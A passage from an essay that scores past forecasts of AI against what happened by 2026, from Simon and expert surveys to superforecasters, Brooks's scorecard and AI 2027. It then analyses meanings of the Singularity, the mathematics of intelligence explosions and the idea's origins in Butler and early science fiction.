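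Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the same judges applied the same rule throughout. In two of the studies, forecasts about information technology scored higher than the rest. Albright's judges found about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Albright suggested that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967 and made long-range forecasts possible.

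The subject of a forecast may therefore matter as much as the forecaster's profession. Clarke and Heinlein wrote a great deal about space travel, a subject on which the RAND panel also did badly, even though it had an engineer's timetable to guide it. Yegge and the Microsoft executives wrote about software and the internet. Their hit rates might well have been reversed if the novelists had mostly forecast computers and the engineers had mostly forecast Moon bases.

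## Forecasts of artificial intelligence compared

Forecasts of artificial intelligence can be compared more fairly than those of Moon bases and web browsers, because researchers, trained forecasters and at least one novelist have all predicted dates for the same technology. Enough of those dates have passed to see who was wrong and whether their predictions were too early or too late.

By late 2026 AI was far ahead of most forecasts in mathematics and programming, and behind many in robotics. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, reached 94 per cent in September 2026. That month an AI seems to have solved a Millennium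 Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each, though formal validation could take several years. Robots had improved much less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, wrote that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around an ordinary home with its steps and clutter.

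### What researchers expected

The founders of AI research expected success far too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the field's pioneers, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Arguably the first result to fit the second forecast came in 1996, when a program settled a sixty-year-old question in algebra.

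In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation. Good was more careful, but he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

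People remember these forecasts because they failed, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what the whole field believed. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues in 1972, hardly any expected human-level machines in less than twenty years, and many thought it would take fifty or more.

The research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has since run much larger surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated almost all the questions from 2016 and 2022, so the answers show how opinion changed. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Taken together, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047.

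Respondents were also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. That date moved from 2164 to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations ought to be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. This inconsistency is a good reason not to take either date literally. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning these into one curve requires judgment calls, first in fitting a distribution to each person's answers and then in combining the distributions.

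Narrower milestones are easier to check. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write a high-school essay that would earn good grades by 2026, and ChatGPT and its successors could do so by 2023. The same respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none did. In a survey of more than a thousand researchers in December 2024, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one in less than two years. The median date marked only an even chance, and some respondents must have thought an early solution possible, but an error of 28 years is still very large.

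### Researchers in the headlines

The public predictions of prominent AI researchers and company heads tend to err the other way. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of them, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses include the forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most distinguished researchers, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025.

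Selecting the most publicised predictions favours extravagant ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, grades every forecast it makes for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial successes, a hit rate of 59 per cent if the partial successes are left out. Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the eighteen months to October 2026, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. That adjustment is useful for short-range claims, but it would not have made Hinton's prediction correct.

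### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks taught at MIT, built humanoid robots from 1992 and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space flight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Some also have a "by" date, and he marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

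In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the eighth review of his predictions, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 per cent.

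That example also shows how easy it is to be right when predicting that something won't happen before a given date. "No earlier than 2027" is correct whether the event happens in 2027, in 2060 or never. New products are usually late, so someone who said "not for ten years" about everything would build an excellent record without understanding any of it. The sceptic Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and such a record is also easier to achieve by predicting no dramatic change within a year. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

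Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are a better test. Brooks expected the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" to arrive between 2023 and 2027 and to grow out of work already published. He counts this prediction as correct because large language models became the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. But language models are themselves deep learning, as he explains elsewhere in the same review, so he is scoring himself generously. He had also expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more often than weekly by 2026, and in mid-2026 he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

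Brooks's table leaves out mathematics and programming, the subjects in which AI advanced fastest. Its AI entries cover robot hands, home robots, deliveries, conversation and animal-like intelligence. Brooks acknowledges a similar omission in rocketry, where he did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times by 2018, would reach 582 launches eight years later.

Even so, Brooks's record supports Luu's view that people forecast best in the fields they know. In 2018 he almost included a prediction that the price of Bitcoin would collapse, but left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. He attributes other people's mistakes to confusing the speeds of different kinds of change. A research idea can spread in months, while a new machine takes years to deploy and decades to change an economy.

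### Trained forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

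| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these probabilities are scored as answers to four yes-or-no questions, the specialists' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Lower is better, and both groups did worse than if they had answered 0.5 every time, which would have scored 0.25. But the four results are closely related, because a model that reasons better will improve on all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

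Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Because specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, they were less accurate on climate technology and more accurate on AI.

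Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Those rules do well on rare events that do not happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Combining the forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so a good record over three years gives little reason to prefer someone's forecasts for the century.

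In 2025 the institute began a three-year project that asks experts, superforecasters and the public for new forecasts every month. It has not yet published an overall accuracy score, but some outcomes are already known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040 at 60 per cent. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the panel gave only a 20 per cent chance that AI would substantially help with a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so it has already provided the help described in the 2030 forecast, and apparently a Millennium Prize solution as well.

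Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecast was still more than sixty points too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd says the forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. He had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in showing that the doubters were wrong, but he also lists the forecasts he got wrong himself.

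Early accounts of one widely reported result said the panel gave a 23 per cent chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would later say that such progress had occurred, rather than how likely it was. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

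Forecasts for a single year have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts by 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, of where the field would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88 against 80.9), and too low on computer use (60 against 72.6) and cybersecurity (62 against 82). Their largest error was on the annual revenue of three leading companies, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

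Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their predictions about 2025 were no more accurate than those of forecasters who expected it to take longer.

### Vinge's two deadlines

The best-known dated forecast of AI by a science-fiction writer is in Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge predicts in the abstract that people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. The website Boys Who Cried AI, which collects failed predictions, lists this one as incorrect because the thirty years ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence.

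In the essay itself, Vinge repeated the thirty-year forecast and then refined it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a sliding deadline, Vinge gave fixed dates for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

These are most fairly scored as two forecasts. The thirty-year forecast has failed, unless one argues that the *means* existed by 2023 and people had not used them yet. That argument is weak because it would be hard to refute. The range forecast remains open until the end of 2030. Its lower limit has already proved right, which was not trivial, since Good had expected such a machine before 2001. Its upper limit was bold, since even twenty-three years later the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave machines an even chance of outdoing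 people at every task by 2061.

Under the rule for classifying forecasts, Vinge's is a science-fiction writer's forecast in a technical paper, but he based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described an August 1992 workshop where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside Moravec's. If the forecast proves correct, practitioners will deserve much of the credit for its dates.

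Scorers in 2030 may still disagree about whether Vinge's event has happened. He allowed for several routes to it, including computer networks and people working closely with machines, and he thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. By that loose standard, the event had almost happened when he wrote. If the standard is an AI that surpasses people at everything, including physical work, the robots of 2026 are far from meeting it. Anyone scoring his range should choose a definition before the deadline.

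### Forecasts written as stories

Some recent forecasters have borrowed a novelist's method, describing the future month by month as if it had happened. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had not yet worked for an AI company, published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that, without the date, a reader might take the post for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Some events came sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI mastered the board game Diplomacy about three years early. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. The result is impressive, but the judge was Scott Alexander, who went on to write the sequel with Kokotajlo, and nobody appears to have published an independent assessment.

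That sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional company whose AI takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, so the story meets the condition that its authors vouch for it. But 2027 was only their most likely single year, and their even-chance dates were somewhat later. The two can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 in 2028 and 12 in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass one half until 2029. A story has to choose one course of events, and if the possible delays are long, the most likely course will tend to be earlier than the even-chance date.

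In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared progress on each measured quantity with their predictions and estimated that the overall pace was about 65 per cent of what they had predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, slightly less than the $20 billion that OpenAI reached. It put that company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. Most of its descriptions of AI agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice were about right, though some were already true when the scenario was published.

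The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but 7 of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which made the forecast look less accurate. In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

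Their own expectations moved much more than that. In January 2026 the group expected AI that could code without human help in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the date by which Kokotajlo saw an even chance of AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

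In November the evaluation group METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had reached about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the story. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had put the probability of so large a contribution by then below 4 per cent. They all now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

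These dates moved by several years and back again within eleven months. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a reader who had planned around any one of these dates would have been badly served. The scenario's pace on benchmarks and revenue is also separate from AI's effect on research, and being behind on one and ahead on the other does not make the scenario right on average.

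### Profession, method or horizon

Set side by side, the main forecasts with dates miss in both directions.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast date | What happened | Forecast date was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: computer is chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By 2000 | Not by then | Too early |
| Researchers: good school essays | 2016 | 2026 | 2022–23 | 3–4 years too late |
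| Researchers: laundry at a shop assistant's speed | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by then | Too early |
| Researchers: famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Open | – |

A forecaster's profession explains little of this. Simon and the researchers surveyed in 2024 worked in the same field and missed by about thirty years in opposite directions. In the 2022 tournament, specialists did better than superforecasters on AI, giving the actual results two and a half times the probability on average, but that advantage disappeared when the institute counted all the questions. How a forecast reaches the public may matter more than the forecaster's job, because journalists repeat the boldest predictions and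 survey medians don't show them.

Much of the size of the errors came from how far ahead people were forecasting. They were close on most benchmarks one year ahead and far too low three years ahead. That can't be the whole explanation, because Todd missed the FrontierMath score by more than sixty points when forecasting only sixteen months ahead. He blames his decision to set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one of 2024, in case the improvement did not last. The best simple rule in the tournament was to extend the current trend. This is probably the most useful lesson for quantities that somebody already measures, though the overestimates on SWE-bench show that a trend can flatten as a score nears its maximum.

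The same people predicted AI too late and hydrogen too early, or essay writing by machines too late and laundry by robots too early. The subject of a forecast explains these errors better than its horizon or method does. A computer can try a proof or a program thousands of times and check the result each time, while a robot has to work among stairs and people, and a new energy technology has to be built and sold. Simon's chess forecast is an exception. It was too early even though chess needs no robot, because the computers of the 1960s were far too slow to play well.

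Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes from one burst of advances between 2022 and 2026. If AI had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent probability for the Olympiad would now seem well judged, and people would cite the 2016 surveys as proof that researchers always promise too much.

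## Three meanings of the Singularity

Scorers in 2030 may disagree about Vinge's forecast partly because people use "Singularity" to mean several things. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and noted that Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several. Most of the argument concerns three claims. *Accelerating change* is the claim that technological progress keeps getting faster. The *intelligence explosion*, Good's term, is a self-reinforcing sequence in which machines design better machines. The *prediction barrier* is the claim that people cannot foresee what happens once greater-than-human intelligence exists.

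The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained about people who mash these claims into "Singularity paste". He argued that the claims support each other in their modest forms but contradict each other in their strong ones. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman machines will neither speed up the trend nor make the future unpredictable.

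### What each claim says, and what would refute it

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, dates the Singularity to 2045, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity*. The modest form of the claim is that each technology helps to create the next, so people underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have already lived through, as they usually do. The strong form is that progress follows curves so smooth that forecasters can use them to predict dates.

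Testing this claim requires defining "pace". An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year adds more every year, but its growth rate is not rising. If the claim is about growth rates, several decades of flat or falling rates in a good measure of technology would be strong evidence against it. Sandberg describes the economist Robin Hanson's attempt to fit estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and in a matter of years in the industrial era, but the growth rate within each era was roughly constant. Growth can therefore be much faster now than in the Stone Age without having sped up recently.

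Good and Yudkowsky are the main advocates of the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why Good's process would not stop after one step. The first machine smarter than humans can improve on anything humans could design, so if humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each of its successors.

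This reasoning does not show how large the improvements will be. Yudkowsky's strong version adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggered only half an improvement on average, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2, and the process would die out. With nine-tenths of an improvement each, the total would be 10, and with one or more it would have no limit.

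The claim would fail if machines became better than people at designing AI but their designs then brought quickly shrinking gains. Chalmers makes an exception for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, so a successful ban on such machines would not refute him. In replies to critics in 1998, Vinge imagined that the explosion could also fail if the effectiveness of software rose only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement in hardware would then only double the gain in software. He did not say this was true, but he thought repeated failures of large software projects would be a symptom of it.

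Vinge is the chief advocate of the prediction barrier. This claim would be false if forecasts made before the Singularity about the world after it turned out better than guesses. Nobody can test this beforehand, so for now people can only examine the reasoning behind the claim.

### Each claim without the other two

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* uses "Singularity" to mean a shift in which information technology takes over most physical and intellectual work, and economic growth rises from about 5 per cent a year to between 70 and 100 per cent. This shift does not require machines that are smarter than people or that redesign themselves, and economists could probably predict much of the result.

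An intelligence explosion could be slow. Suppose that each machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent by some agreed measure. After 40 years the machines would be 6.7 times as intelligent as the first, but their rate of improvement would have stayed the same. If they also kept the goals their designers gave them, people might foresee much of what they did. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff, according to *What are the differences between a singularity*.

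The prediction barrier can arise without acceleration or self-improvement. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year until it passes the human level. If minds greater than ours are unpredictable, the barrier begins at that point.

### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity or an equation otherwise stops giving a meaningful answer. Fast growth does not always lead to one. A quantity *x* that grows exponentially, in proportion to its size (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*), keeps doubling at regular intervals but never reaches infinity.

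Now let growth depend slightly more than proportionally on size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^(1+*e*), where *e* is any number above zero (not the 2.718 of natural logarithms). If *x* starts at *x*₀, solving the equation gives

1/*x*^*e* = 1/*x*₀^*e* − *ekt*

The right-hand side falls steadily, and *x* becomes infinite when it reaches zero, which happens at

*t*\* = 1/(*e*·*k*·*x*₀^*e*)

With *x*₀ = 1, *k* = 0.05 and *e* = 1, that is 1/0.05, or 20 years. Both kinds of growth start at 5 per cent a year and look much alike for the first decade.

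| Year | Exponential (*e* = 0) | Diverging (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

The date depends heavily on *e*. If *e* is 0.1, the quantity takes 200 years to diverge, and at year 20 it has grown 2.87-fold, compared with 2.72-fold for the exponential. Historical figures for technology are far too rough to distinguish the two, so a good fit to past data cannot show whether the quantity will diverge in two centuries or never.

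A quantity can also grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of growth proportional to *x* log *x*, which produces an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. Monthly growth rates of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent are therefore not a sign that a quantity will reach infinity in finite time.

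Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, arrived at divergence in 1985 by considering speed. If AI systems design computer chips and take two years to double the chips' speed, they then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of year 4. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... years, therefore approaches 4 years without exceeding it, and infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

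Even if each generation is shorter than the last, the moment of infinite speed may never come. If the generations took 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4 years (2 divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on), their total length would grow without limit. Chalmers calls Solomonoff's process a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a faster mind need not be a better one. Vinge made the same point in 1993 by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

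### What physical limits leave of the claim

No real computer will become infinitely fast. Energy is finite, and because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Sandberg also cites a physical limit on how much information a one-kilogram system one metre in radius can hold, about 10⁴³ bits.

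A more immediate obstacle is the time it takes to build and test each new generation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The minimum differs between technologies. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* notes that improving software has the shortest delay, the time needed to train a new model, while improving chip production has the longest, because it requires building factories.

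Suppose physics allows chips a trillion times faster than the first, or about 40 doublings. In the idealised series, the machines reach that limit about a ten-thousandth of a second before the end of year 4. If no generation can take less than a month, they need just under seven years, and if none can take less than a year, they need 41. The minimum generation time therefore affects the timetable far more than the physical limit does. Together, these constraints reduce the claim to a very large rise that may or may not be sudden. Chalmers uses "singularity" in this moderate sense, for Good's mechanism whether or not it leads to infinity. Vinge told his critics that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite, and that this implication was probably the name's greatest weakness.

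Human population is an example of how such a curve can end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted past population to a curve of the *e* = 1 type and found that it reached infinity around 2026. He gave the date as Friday 13 November, which *1960* calls mostly a joke. That Friday has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) explains that growth fell below the curve after about 1970, mostly because people were having fewer children. The curve had described earlier growth well, and since population can't become infinite, it correctly implied that growth would have to slow before 2026. But it didn't indicate whether the cause would be smaller families or famine.

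Some measures can become infinite harmlessly. If a machine never fails, its average time between failures is infinite, but this only means that its reliability has reached 100 per cent.

### Can anyone see past the barrier?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to the unknowable much sooner. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* describes how some novelists have avoided the problem by ending the story before the event, and others by telling it through people or animals left behind. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are in suspended animation when the rest of humanity vanishes. Such stories can explore what it would be like to miss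 the Singularity, but they do not forecast what it would bring.

If nothing after the Singularity can be foreseen, neither writers nor engineers can be guides to what follows, whatever their record with satellites or computer chips. Forecasts of the event itself, including Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, would be unaffected because they don't depend on foreseeing what comes after it. But there would be no point in warning people about the post-human world or promising them anything from it.

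Vinge's essay raises the possibility of human extinction, and of minds like ours surviving only as components of larger ones. He also imagines people living almost as long as the universe, though he thought that a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He hedges most of this, but states flatly that the post-Singularity world "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking". From this and the copying and merging of minds, he argues that the new era will be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. Taken literally, this argument breaks his own rule that we could not understand superhuman minds, because it depends on knowing something about them.

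One defence is that Vinge was describing scenarios rather than making forecasts. He told his critics in 1998 that his conjectures were not consistent with one another and that scenarios help show which symptoms to watch for. This defence applies to most of the essay, though not to the statement about networking. But he also said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Speculation can save lives only if some guesses about superhumans are more likely to be right than others, and the strict barrier rules that out.

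In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and they most often criticized the claim of unknowability. Vinge's main reply was to weaken that claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The debate continued on a mailing list, where Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Lorrey (1998), in *Re*, quotes Hanson's later complaint that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

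The complaint is fair, since almost any future could count as less understandable. Some people already argue that earlier cultures could not have predicted today's networked life, and that a Singularity of sorts has therefore happened. But the weaker claim can eventually be tested, because it implies that forecasts reaching past the event should do worse than forecasts over equally long periods that do not.

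Hanson also argued that any creature with human-level thinking could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against this, but his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He had come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no cleverer than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition.

People may be able to predict some of what a mind does without understanding it. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, arguing that to know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did. That is true of its moves, but a beginner who could not have guessed any of them could still have predicted that Deep Blue would beat the local champion. The beginner also knew the rules, and so knew some things Deep Blue would never do. Similarly, unless current physics is wrong,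 no superhuman machine will send a signal faster than light. Vinge accepted that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach.

The weakness of the chess example is that everyone knows the aim is checkmate. Someone who did not know a superhuman machine's goals could work out some of what it could not do, but very little of what it would do. How well anyone can predict what happens after the Singularity therefore depends largely on how much people know about those goals. Engineers may have an advantage over novelists, but only if building a mind reveals its goals.

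The barrier might also come later than the first superhuman machine. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a profoundly different kind of mind, and he based his best guesses about the post-human world on the strong kind. A million fast, human-like researchers would invent things nobody expected, but people know a good deal about what researchers want and how they work. The period before strong superhumanity might therefore be about as predictable as any other time of rapid invention.

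## Where the Singularity idea came from

Samuel Butler stated the prediction barrier in 1872, before computers existed, in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The novel's argument about machines began as an 1863 letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, when Butler was a sheep farmer and had not yet published a novel.

### Butler's letter and his novel

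In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler compared the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and remarked that plants and animals had developed far more slowly. He decided that people were creating their own successors, which would one day keep them as people keep horses and dogs. He thought the machines would probably be kind, because they would need people to feed and repair them, but he still recommended destroying every machine. The title acknowledges his debt to Darwin, whose *Origin of Species* had come out in 1859. It is less clear how seriously he meant the letter, since he also describes the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ inherited from earlier pipes.

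Butler noticed that machines already helped to make other machines, but he did not foresee an intelligence explosion. In his account people improved the machines, and he thought the day when two steam engines might mate was very remote.

In the preface to a revised edition of *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that he rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. The finished version, *The Book of the Machines*, is a treatise by an imaginary philosopher. The philosopher supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points to how far machines have come in the last thousand. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He also suggests that a new kind of mind may arise, as different from ours as an animal's is from a plant's. He thinks it would be absurd to try to define such a mind, because it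 would be "so foreign to man" that human experience could not help anyone conceive of it.

Butler's passage describes the prediction barrier 111 years before Vinge first wrote about it under the name Singularity. It does not count as Butler's forecast, because he gave it to a character in a satire, and a forecast counts only if the author vouches for the event outside the story.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* links Butler to Vinge. In the novel, a past revolt called the Butlerian Jihad has led to a ban on thinking machines, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes the name as an allusion to Butler. Vinge cited *Dune* in *The Coming Technological Singularity* when he argued that such bans would not work. He took the ban from *Dune*, but nothing in the essay indicates that he got the barrier from Butler.

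### Machines that build better machines

Other writers imagined evolving machines before anyone had built an electronic computer. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, which surveys this early fiction, quotes Sydney Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929). Wright says that people of the early twentieth century could no more have conceived what was coming than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral. The idea is close to Butler's, but that does not prove Wright had read him.

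In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), machines do the designing. John W. Campbell was then 22, according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, and he later edited *Astounding*, the leading American science-fiction magazine. His story is set in 2538, when machines do all the work and only two million people are left. Aliens attack with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines spend a day building a new brain, F-1, and fill it with all scientific knowledge.

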